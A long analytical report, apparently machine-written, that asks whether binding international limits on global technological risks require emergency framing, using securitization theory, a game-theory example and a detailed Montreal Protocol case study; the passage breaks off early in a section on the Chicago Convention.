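# Does binding cooperation on global technological risks require emergency framing?

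## The claim that binding limits need an emergency, and how to test it

Some technologies create dangers that no single government can contain. Chemicals released in one country thin the ozone layer worldwide, and an engineered pathogen can cross any border. Governments respond by issuing declarations, adopting voluntary standards, and sometimes accepting a binding limit, meaning a legal obligation on states to cap, cut or forbid an activity. People who study AI governance disagree about what leads governments to accept binding limits.

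One view is that states restrain a profitable or militarily useful technology only after someone has presented it to them as an emergency, usually as a threat to the survival of a nation or of humanity. Emergency framing here means presenting a risk as so urgent and grave that ordinary political bargaining must be set aside.

Sceptics usually point to three regimes: the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone; the safety rules for international flights under the Chicago Convention of 1944; and the technical coordination that keeps the internet's names, numbers and protocols consistent. All three look like the work of routine diplomacy and patient engineering. People make several versions of the claim, and whether any of these regimes refutes it depends on the version.

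### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful

The strongest version of the claim is that binding limits on a dangerous technology are impossible without emergency framing first. Even a long list of treaties that followed an alarm cannot prove this, because a single clear exception would disprove it.

Published arguments tend to be narrower. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) argue that a system for registering, monitoring and controlling all AI above some capability level "would likely require a prior securitization", roughly a prior acceptance that AI endangers survival. This claim is hedged and concerns only one very demanding policy.

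The claim that emergency framing is necessary is easily confused with the claim that it is sufficient, meaning that enough alarm will produce a treaty. Cases where there was loud alarm and no treaty refute the second claim, but they don't show that states can agree to binding limits without emergency framing.

The modest version of the claim is that emergency framing makes binding agreement more likely. This is probably what many people mean when they say that governments "need" a scare. A single counterexample would not refute it. It is also the hardest version to test, because a proper test would compare how often states agree with and without an alarm across many similar dangers, and only a handful of such treaties exist, none of them very similar.

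### How an issue becomes an emergency

The best-known account of the process comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School of security studies. They call it securitization. Wæver was using the term by 1995, and their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* is the classic statement of the theory. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, describes the steps. An actor with some authority, such as a minister or a general, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the "referent object", is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a national identity or the planet's climate. If an audience accepts the declaration, the actor gains licence to take exceptional measures, which are steps outside the normal rules and procedures of law and politics. Until the audience accepts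 it, the declaration is only an attempt, which the theory calls a securitizing move.

This sequence does not depend on how large the danger really is. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, but governments accept road deaths as normal and have treated terrorism as an emergency since September 2001. So the severity of a technological risk cannot by itself show whether a treaty on it came about because the risk was treated as an emergency. One has to look at what people said and who accepted it.

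Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not recommend this. They saw security as negative, a failure to handle an issue within normal politics, according to a summary in E-International Relations, an online publication on world affairs. They worried that security talk moves decisions beyond the reach of legal and political checks. They also worried about escalation, in which a state that arms for its own safety alarms its neighbours into arming too, leaving everyone less safe. In the long run they preferred desecuritization, which means returning an issue from emergency mode to ordinary bargaining. Some critics answer that a danger like climate change is dire enough to need the resources that only an emergency mobilises. These critics have a strong point if the necessity claim is true, because ordinary bargaining would then never produce a binding limit on anything dangerous.

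Taking a danger seriously does not require emergency politics. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates threats from risks. A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy's missile. A risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a fleet of badly inspected aircraft. People defend themselves against threats but govern risks with long-term precaution. Risk framing here means presenting a danger as something to manage through precaution and regulation, without exceptional measures. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, add that threats loom while risks can be uncertain and distant. They also see a hazard in blurring the two. Conditions that might one day allow a catastrophe are everywhere, so a government that meets each of them with emergency powers may never give those powers up.

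Scholars disagree about whether risk framing is a form of securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat it as one, which they call "risk-based securitization", even though the texts they place in that category neither invoke an existential threat nor call for exceptional measures. Corry insists that risk framing is distinct from securitization. The definition matters because if arguing for precaution and safety margins already counts as securitization, nearly every possible counterexample is ruled out by definition. Corry's distinction suits the present question better, because the claim at issue is that ordinary bargaining has to give way, and under risk framing it continues.

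### When securitization is a duty

The claims so far are about causes. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Rita Floyd asks the moral question of when an actor must securitize, rather than merely being free to. She argues that the duty arises only as a last resort, after someone has tried feasible, less harmful options at least once and they have demonstrably failed. The securitization must also meet the usual conditions for being justified, including just cause, right intention and proportionality. Before those options have failed, securitization may be permissible if it seems to have the best chance of success, but it is not required.

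Floyd insists on trying milder policies first mainly because watching them fail is stronger evidence than a forecast that they will, and she thinks only the stronger evidence can override an actor's freedom to choose its own response. Milder policies may also reduce the danger even where they do not remove it. And exceptional measures often infringe rights that a just state has to protect, so a low threshold for using them would repeatedly put such states in conflicts between duties. She allows exceptions where the evidence already exists, so a government with ballistic missiles on their way to it need not try diplomacy first.

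That exception makes the moral question depend partly on the causal one. If every binding limit on record had involved an emergency, a government could argue that it already knew ordinary negotiation was hopeless and didn't need to try it. A solid counterexample rules out that argument. But a duty to securitize in a particular case would be weak evidence about whether states in general can agree without securitizing.

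### Language, urgency and disaster

Discussions of this subject often use "crisis" to mean a way of talking, a shortage of time or an event in the world. These can occur separately, so testing the claim requires sorting treaties by which of them were present.

Security language can be common while politics goes on as usual. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article on climate politics, observes that talk of apocalypse has rarely led to extraordinary measures and has mostly accompanied piecemeal, technocratic ones. Negotiations can also be urgent without any talk of survival. Negotiators who face an expiring agreement or a product about to reach the market may work through the night and still bargain in the ordinary way.

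A disaster differs from emergency framing because it happens whether or not anyone calls it an emergency. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI rules "may only become possible" once the costs of inaction grow too great to ignore. That argument is about real crises, not security language. A treaty drafted after an industrial accident by inspectors who never mentioned survival would fit it well, but would be a counterexample to the claim that binding limits need emergency framing.

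### What a counterexample needs

A case has to meet three conditions before it can refute the necessity claim.

- The risk comes from a technology and is global in reach.
- States accepted a binding limit on it. A voluntary standard does not qualify, and neither does a declaration or a duty merely to consult.
- Nobody had framed the risk as an emergency before states agreed to the limit. What leaders say at the signing ceremony, or twenty years later, has no bearing on this.

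The third condition is the hardest to apply because someone has to decide what counts as evidence for it. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the theory and its applications, finds that the Copenhagen School left the idea of audience acceptance vague. Buzan and his co-authors require only that the argument gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and researchers have struggled to say what resonance looks like in practice. A study of trafficking in Central Asia proposes treating a change of policy as the sign of acceptance. That may work elsewhere, but it would make this test circular. A binding limit is itself a change of policy, so every treaty that set one would count as proof that its audience had accepted an emergency, and no counterexample could exist.

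The evidence therefore has to be independent of the treaty. Speeches and memoranda from before the agreement are useful, and so is any sign that governments bypassed their normal procedures. The opinions that matter are those of the people who can commit the state to a treaty, so alarm in the newspapers is weak evidence that a cabinet acted out of alarm. The review recounts that Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support for invading Iraq in 2003 but secured the formal agreement of Parliament, the body that could authorise the policy.

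A workable standard for the condition is whether emergency framing was prominent among the people who made the decision. Somebody calls almost any danger a catastrophe, so disqualifying a case because one person did would make the necessity claim impossible to refute. Counting only formally declared emergencies would make it too easy to refute. In some cases, a prominent figure offered the framing but the decision-makers dismissed it. Such a case fails the third condition as written, but it would still be good evidence that states can agree to a limit without securitization, which requires an audience to accept the framing.

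### Depth: how much a treaty changes

A treaty might meet all three conditions and still be weak evidence if the states that signed it gave up nothing they wanted to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) supplied the standard tool for this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

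They reply that a good record of compliance may mean only that states chose easy treaties, and they illustrate this with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

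The counterpart of musical difficulty is depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe what they would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from the situation at signing or the trend in the years before, though they admit that both are crude. Even crude estimates can show that an agreement was shallow. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union was binding and dealt with the gravest danger of its day, but it required little change. It froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish those they had under construction.

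Deeper treaties are harder to sustain, as a numerical example in the paper illustrates. Two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If either cheats, the other temporarily raises its own tariffs in retaliation. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of only two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the necessary punishment gets longer. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 percent, so the direction matters more than the numbers. The paper reports the same pattern in world trade, where governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments.

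Shallow agreements are weak counterexamples to the necessity claim. A defender can grant that, even without an emergency, states will agree to give up what they do not want, and restate the claim for deep limits only, which is the version worth arguing about. Downs and colleagues class the Montreal Protocol as shallow, and if they are right, the most famous counterexample is much weaker. Their work also suggests a rival explanation, that deep limits may need enforcement, which does not require an emergency.

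### Two games and a worked example

The need for enforcement depends on the kind of problem states face, and two kinds from game theory matter most here. In a coordination game, each party wants to do what the others do. For example, two navies choosing a radio frequency for distress calls may not care which one they use, as long as it is the same one. Once they have agreed, neither gains by switching, so the agreement largely enforces itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none defected. Each party therefore has a reason to break an agreement as soon as it is signed.

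A dangerous technology need not be either, as an invented example shows. Two states can each race to develop the technology or hold back. A state that races gains 12. Each state that races also adds a 10 percent chance of an accident in which both states each lose L. With one racer, the expected damage to each state is 0.1L, and with two it is 0.2L. If both hold back, each gets zero.

A state deciding alone compares its gain of 12 with the extra 0.1L that its own racing inflicts on it, so it races if L is below 120, whatever the other state does. If the two states decided together, they would compare 12 − 0.2L each with zero and prefer a mutual halt if L is above 60. The thresholds differ because a state deciding alone ignores the half of the damage from its racing that falls on its neighbour.

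| Loss L | Both hold back (each) | Only one races (racer / other) | Both race (each) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 7 / −5 | 2 | Both race, and no treaty is worth having |
| 90 | 0 | 3 / −9 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 150 | 0 | −3 / −15 | −18 | Each holds back without a treaty |

A binding limit is useful to the two states only between 60 and 120. Below 60, both are better off racing. Above 120, each holds back out of self-interest, so a treaty would be shallow, requiring only what they would do anyway, however frightening the technology is.

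Emergency framing can be modelled as a change in governments' estimate of L. If it raises their estimate from 50 to 90, a treaty that was pointless becomes worth negotiating. It does not make the treaty hold, because each state could still gain 3 by cheating on a partner that complies. Raising the estimate from 90 to 150 would remove that temptation, but so would any penalty larger than 3, such as a trade measure (a treaty rule that restricts commerce with states outside the treaty or in breach of it). A cheap substitute for the technology would also work. If it cuts the gain from racing from 12 to 8, the thresholds fall to 40 and 80, and at L = 90 each state holds back voluntarily. A calm scientific assessment can also raise the estimate of L as effectively as an alarm can, if governments trust it.

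Alarm can also make a treaty less likely by raising the value governments place on racing. Suppose the framing is national and presents the danger as a threat to the country from a rival who gets there first. Each government may then value racing at 20 instead of 12. The thresholds rise to 100 and 200, and at L = 90 the two states prefer racing to any treaty, although the accident is as likely and as costly as before. Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar whose dissertation abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, made a related argument that real great powers act together when they see humanity as the thing to protect, and fail to when their fear of each other is stronger.

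The example assumes that both governments estimate the same L, but real governments often disagree. Suppose one puts the loss at 150 and the other at 50. The worried state holds back and the relaxed one races. The relaxed state has no reason to join a treaty that offers only mutual restraint, because it expects to gain 7 by racing alone. The worried state expects to lose 15 if that happens. If it pays the relaxed state between 7 and 15 to hold back, both are better off by their own estimates, and the relaxed state can accept without becoming alarmed.

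## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol is the counterexample that sceptics usually cite first. In September 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, which were profitable and, by the usual industrial tests, safe. The danger was global and came from a technology, and the limits were binding, so the treaty is a counterexample if governments reached it without emergency framing. That depends on what the negotiators knew and said before they signed, and many accounts get the order of events wrong.

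### From hypothesis to treaty

The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, and the related halons. Chemists developed the first CFCs in the 1930s as refrigerants to replace toxic or flammable gases. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and plastic foam and used them to clean microchips. Halons were used to put out fires, especially in aircraft.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs could be destroying ozone. Unlike most gases, CFCs don't break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere. They drift slowly up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. Stratospheric ozone, though sparse, absorbs UV-B, ultraviolet light that damages DNA and can cause skin cancer.

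Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recounts that an executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative". American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency banned CFCs from most spray cans the following year.

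International talks went badly. From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its spray-can ban, which would have cost the United States almost nothing extra, and European governments refused. In March 1985 states concluded the Vienna Convention, a framework for research and cooperation with very little about emissions. Two months later a British team reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent below its 1960s level, a loss now known as the ozone hole. The team had hesitated to publish such a strange result. American and Japanese satellites had failed to flag the loss because their software discarded readings that far below model predictions.

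The hole therefore became public after the first ozone treaty and more than two years before the second. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, said that most scientists at the time considered the hole an anomaly, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. He said that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in the industrial countries live, and that the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. The available ground-level UV-B readings had fallen. Benedick called the treaty "preventive action on a global scale", a response to a theory about the future rather than to damage already done.

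Formal negotiations opened in December 1986, and delegates signed the protocol in Montreal on 16 September 1987. While they settled the text, an expedition was taking measurements over Antarctica. About two weeks after the signing, it announced that it had found high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review of all the measurements to date, found that ozone had thinned over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. It also firmly linked CFCs and halons to the Antarctic ozone hole. The US Senate had approved the treaty unanimously the day before the panel reported.

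Scientists proved that CFCs had caused the ozone hole after governments agreed to the first cuts but before they agreed to complete phase-outs. The popular story wrongly puts the proof before any government action. Sunstein makes a similar mistake when he lists the 1988 panel's findings among those that "helped to pave the way" to negotiations that had ended six months earlier. At London in 1990, the parties agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. Later revisions tightened the timetables again and increased the number of controlled chemicals from eight to more than ninety.

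### How the treaty binds

The core of the protocol is a schedule that required industrial countries to freeze their CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by a fifth, and reach a 50 percent cut by 1998. It also required them to freeze halons from 1992. Because 1986 was already over, no country could inflate its baseline by producing more before the limits began. The 50 percent figure was a compromise between an American proposal of 95 percent and a European offer of a freeze.

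Negotiators of the Montreal Protocol disagreed over whether to limit consumption or production of ozone-depleting chemicals. Robert Reinstein, a US trade official who negotiated the control article, described the dispute in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The European Community wanted to limit only production. It exported about 40 percent of what it made, so under a production cap it could keep supplying its own users by exporting less, leaving its foreign customers with the shortage. Over dinner, Reinstein and a European counterpart agreed to limit both. Each had orders to hold firm, so they got a Swedish delegate to propose the compromise and then pretended to be intrigued. The compromise also let companies close some plants and run others near capacity,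 because chemical plants lose money when they run far below capacity.

No country wanted to bind itself while its competitors stayed free. The treaty therefore needed ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. According to Militello's *The Battle of Montreal* (2019), this meant in practice that the United States had to ratify, along with either the European Community or six other large consumers. The treaty took effect in January 1989.

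Outsiders posed a different problem. A refrigerator maker in a country that had not joined could go on using cheap CFCs and undercut everyone who had switched. The negotiators answered with trade measures in three tiers:

- a ban on trade with non-parties in the chemicals themselves;
- restrictions on products containing them, such as refrigerators, from a list to follow later;
- a study of whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics.

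Reinstein said the purpose was to tell countries like South Korea, which had stayed away from the talks, that they would not profit by remaining outside. To satisfy world trade rules, the parties exempted any non-party that could show it was taking equivalent action, but only Colombia ever qualified.

Poorer countries used few CFCs and saw little reason to give them up. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, provided their use per person stayed under a ceiling. In 1990 the parties added a fund to help these countries pay for the switch. The fund resembles the side payment at the end of the worked example above.

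The schedule was also easy to tighten. Parties can speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and the result binds those who voted against it. Only new chemicals require an amendment that each state must ratify. Loosening the schedule was harder. Under the 1987 text, cancelling the final step from a 20 to a 50 percent cut took a two-thirds vote by parties accounting for two-thirds of consumption. Standing panels of experts review the science and the available substitutes and advise on the next step. Industry takes part in this directly. When the parties were adding a solvent to the list in 1990, someone proposed also covering a closely related form of the molecule. Reinstein asked the company chemists sitting behind him whether that form harmed ozone, and they told him it did not.

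### Whether states have kept to it

Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the substances banned under the Montreal Protocol, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The Antarctic ozone hole still varies with the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of polar winds held cold air in place. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, reported that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals had been as high as in 2000.

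The most serious known breach involved CFC-11, a gas used mainly to blow foam. Production for such uses should have ended worldwide in 2010, but emissions rose between 2012 and 2017. Scientists detected the rise by sampling the air, without relying on government reports. About 60 percent of it came from eastern China, where factories had probably made the gas in violation of the treaty, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*. After the finding became public in 2018, the other parties demanded action and China announced new inspections, as NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* recounts. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to their average for 2008 to 2012. Some of the damage may still come, because foam releases its gas slowly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* estimated the extra stock in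 eastern China at up to 112,000 tonnes, but concluded that the world had probably avoided any substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

That episode is modest evidence about enforcement. The cheating was easy to detect because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere, and it was corrected within about two years of being exposed, without sanctions. But substitutes had existed for decades by then, and China had little at stake in defending foam makers who cheated to use a cheaper ingredient.

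A legal gap is now a larger worry than cheating. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 percent leaks and that this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent leaks. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

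### Why governments agreed

Sunstein's explanation is self-interest. His main evidence is the EPA's estimate, made at the time of the treaty, of what the treaty would do for the United States. He takes the figures from the economist Scott Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft*. Monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
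|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits to the US | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the Montreal Protocol's benefit is avoided illness. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody acted, and about 200,000 with a 50 percent cut in ozone-depleting chemicals.

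Projections to 2165 are fragile, and they depend on giving distant deaths nearly as much weight as present ones. Sunstein allows that the EPA may have wanted a favourable answer. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits to the United States of acting alone fiftyfold, the benefits would still have exceeded the costs. In the terms of the worked example, the United States would have held back whatever the others did. Sunstein concludes that there was no prisoner's dilemma, because the key countries had no incentive to defect.

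That is right about the United States but too strong as a claim about every country. The Americans wanted a treaty because acting alone would have delayed the loss of half the ozone layer without preventing it, as the bottom row of the table shows. Other countries' participation was worth about another $2.2 trillion to the United States. Sunstein concedes that some governments would have cut less, or not at all, without assurance that others were cutting too. He suggests that developing countries needed payment partly because ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin.

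For governments like these, the trade measures may have been decisive. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein on enforcement and on leakage, the risk that production moves to countries outside the agreement. DuPont also warned that a phase-out had to include as many countries as possible, or other manufacturers would relocate to states that had not signed. The trade ban made relocation pointless by closing the largest markets to the relocated goods. How much the ban achieved is hard to measure because, as Reinstein said, the parties never had to use it, which could mean either that the threat worked or that it was unnecessary. South Korea, the country Reinstein most had in mind, missed the Montreal talks but attended the next round, in London, which is consistent with the threat having worked.

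Companies also changed sides. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users that had formed to fight regulation, accepted international controls. DuPont backed a freeze. Sunstein admits that the motives are unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, the spray-can ban had already pushed American firms to look for alternatives, and a worldwide limit would create a market for any they found. European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes. Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) had none ready, so the British government resisted controls. Benedick's team once found an official European instruction typed on the letterhead of a French CFC producer.

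Benedick, by contrast, says that the 1987 targets lay beyond the best technology then available, and that the treaty itself brought about the substitutes by guaranteeing that the CFC market would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T soon announced a cleaning fluid for circuit boards made from citrus fruit. The two accounts can both be partly true. DuPont and a few others had promising chemicals in 1986 but no reason to build factories for them until governments left CFCs with no future. The main point for this report is that the cost of restraint was already falling when governments signed, and fell faster afterwards.

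Downs and his colleagues class the treaty as shallow. The American figures support them, because a country that gains by acting alone gives up nothing by promising to act. Many states also cut sooner and further than the treaty required, as one would expect if it demanded little, though Sunstein notes that they may have done so because the treaty was coming. The treaty more clearly demanded something of Europe. Its governments wanted a freeze but accepted a 50 percent cut, in an industry that earned Britain and France export income. That was a real concession from their stated position, although cheap substitutes soon made it smaller than they had feared.

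### Grundmann's objection

In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) thinks Sunstein has simplified the history to fit a lesson. Sunstein had written in the *New York Times* that President Reagan embraced cost-benefit analysis and so became an "environmentalist hero". Grundmann replies that such analysis "didn't play a decisive role". In his account, a coalition of atmospheric scientists and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the United Nations Environment Programme pushed for strict controls and prevailed over resistance from the White House. Luck also helped, because American producers wanted European rivals to face rules like their own, and European opposition softened after the German Greens entered parliament.

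Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on Benedick's memoir, *Ozone Diplomacy*. Grundmann cites it for the coalition and the White House's mistakes, while Sunstein cites it for the "major break" that came when the President's Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the costs.

The dates partly settle the disagreement. According to Militello, the negotiating instructions that American agencies approved in November 1986 already called for a freeze followed by long-run reductions, with illustrative steps of 20, 50 and 90 percent. The council's study came in 1987, when officials in the administration who were hostile to regulation were trying to reverse those instructions. So the study may explain why the United States kept its strong position, but not why it adopted it. Grundmann better explains who wanted the treaty. Sunstein can still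 argue that the coalition won because its demands cost the country so little, and Grundmann does not dispute this, since he too thinks the phase-out proved much easier than industry had claimed.

### Did an emergency come first?

None of these explanations needs an emergency. That does not show that there wasn't one.

The main testimony that the negotiation was calm comes from Benedick. He testified that environmental groups in the 1980s "generally avoided invoking apocalypse", and he insisted that his own delegation never exaggerate the science, so that its opponents could not use exaggerations against it. His evidence needs some discounting because he was speaking eighteen years later and used the ozone story to criticise climate campaigners for alarmism.

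Governments' actions support him, however. The American position went through a cabinet-level council, economists costed it, and trade lawyers checked it against the world trade rules. Company executives sat in on the talks. The resulting schedule gave industry eleven years to get halfway to eliminating the chemicals. No government seems to have set aside its ordinary procedures. In the preamble, the parties said they were determined to act by "taking precautionary measures", and *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle* (Morris, 2021) treats the whole treaty as an exercise in precaution. The treaty seems as clear a case as any of what Corry calls governing a risk.

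Late in the talks, opponents within the Reagan administration argued that people could protect themselves with cowboy hats and sunglasses. Congress and the press ridiculed the remark, and Reagan sided with Benedick. Still, the opponents would not have made such a remark if their colleagues had accepted that survival was at stake.

The ozone hole offers some evidence for the opposing view, that a sense of emergency helped produce the treaty. Negotiations had stalled when the hole made headlines, and countries agreed to the treaty two years later. Sunstein quotes a study saying that the discovery "dramatically transformed the politics" of the talks, and Reinstein called it "one of the big events" affecting them. Militello, by contrast, says that the British findings on the hole had a negligible effect and that the American research community mattered more.

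The political scientist Karen Litfin (1994), in *Ozone Discourses*, offers a way to reconcile them. She argues that much depended on how "knowledge brokers", the people who carried science to policymakers, framed and interpreted the facts. On her account, the ozone hole strengthened the argument for precaution even though nobody had yet explained it. This is plausible because the models had failed to predict a 40 percent loss, which made their forecast of twenty safe years less credible. A negotiator could exclude the hole from the evidence as a possible anomaly and still find colleagues more willing to act without proof.

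If Litfin is right, the ozone hole made people worry more, which is different from accepting that there was an emergency. Its effect was also slow. More than a year and a half passed between the *Nature* paper and the start of formal talks. In that time the American companies changed sides, and a large international assessment concluded that continued growth in CFCs would cause serious ozone loss. Either of these developments, or the hole itself, could have broken the stalemate. The Europeans, whose consent was the hardest to get, still wanted only a freeze in 1987, two years after the hole became public knowledge.

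People with the power to negotiate made one real attempt at emergency framing. Sunstein reports that in 1985 the United States began to stress a new theory that ozone might collapse suddenly, with catastrophic results, and argued that this worst case justified immediate action. The argument failed to persuade European leaders, its intended audience, who called it "scare-mongering" and said that the Americans had panicked. It may have been more persuasive in the United States, where in 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and eventual elimination. But the resolution asked the president to keep to an existing negotiating position.

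Nathan Sears reads the case differently. According to *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin 2024), he examined ten dangers to humanity and counted the ozone hole as an at least partly successful humanity securitization, meaning that states came to treat humanity as a whole as the thing under threat. On this reading, expert communities did much of the persuading. His classification deserves some weight, because the image of the planet losing its protective shield was vivid and authoritative scientists used it. But ozone is not among the three cases that his dissertation studies in full, according to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears also defines failure as an existential framing that does not lead states to respond adequately. If success is the opposite, the treaty's effectiveness is part of the reason for calling the securitization successful, which is the circularity described earlier.

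Later descriptions don't show how the negotiators framed the risk either. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025) write in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* that policymakers faced "an existential risk". They may have, but the negotiators of 1987 did not generally describe it to each other that way.

The first cut is a good counterexample to the claim that states never accept binding limits without securitization. A prominent government tried an emergency argument, and the governments that most needed persuading rejected it but signed anyway. The cut is a weaker counterexample to the modest claim that alarm helps, because the public worried about skin cancer and the ozone hole throughout, at least in the United States. It is weaker still against the claim about deep limits, because the country that pushed hardest had so little to lose.

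### The phase-out after 1988

Conditions had changed by the time governments moved from halving CFCs to abolishing them. The Trends Panel had shown that ozone depletion was under way over the most populous parts of the northern hemisphere and that the models behind the treaty had underestimated it. Benedick called the findings "profoundly disquieting". Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and then ozone had collapsed. By 1988 the level was 3 and rising. Stabilising it there would have made the hole permanent. Recovery required bringing chlorine back down to 2, which a 50 percent cut could not do. Further increases might also cross other thresholds that no one could predict.

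A defender of the claim that emergency framing is necessary can fairly cite this sequence as evidence. Governments agreed to a mild limit before the alarming proof appeared and a severe one afterward, and those that had resisted for a decade gave way. By 1990 the European Community, which had recently been the main obstacle, was pressing for a firm timetable.

But other things also changed in those years. Substitutes reached the market, and ICI saw more clearly that it could profit from them, so British resistance lost its commercial basis. Developing countries got their fund. Calculations of atmospheric chlorine gave governments a reason to phase the chemicals out completely, even without a sense of emergency. The Trends Panel may have moved governments as a trusted assessment rather than as an alarm. To tell which, one would need to know how ministers at London described the danger to their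 own cabinets, and whether they thought it suspended ordinary bargaining. Their conduct suggests they did not, since they negotiated over money, dates and exemptions, and made the changes through the procedures they had set up in 1987.

The phase-out is therefore poor evidence for either side. It followed a shock, so it cannot show that states will abolish a valuable technology without one. But before the shock, while most scientists still thought the ozone hole was an anomaly, states had already agreed to a treaty with a schedule they could tighten and a trade ban against non-parties.

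## Civil aviation safety under the Chicago Convention

Civil aviation is a different kind of test from the Montreal Protocol, which required governments to give up something they were using, because the governments that wrote aviation's rules wanted more flying. Delegates signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago on 7 December 1944, and it took effect in April 1947. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that now has 193 member states and that some writers on AI would like to copy.

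Aviation is an awkward example for sceptics of the claim that binding cooperation requires emergency framing, because its rules may not be limits at all and governments negotiated the Chicago Convention during the Second World War.

### What the delegates settled

More than fifty governments sent delegates to Chicago, and they argued mainly about commercial rights. The United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted airlines to be free to fly wherever they found customers. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes. Neither gave way, so the conference left most commercial rights for governments to negotiate later, usually in pairs. Safety caused much less disagreement. Many of the governments had shared technical rules since the Paris Convention of 1919, which the new treaty replaced.

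The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (United Nations, 1948) opens with the principle that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, no airline may run a scheduled international service into a country without that country's permission. In practice, states use these clauses to enforce common rules, because a government that doubts the safety of a foreign airline can refuse it permission.

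### How a rule reaches an airline

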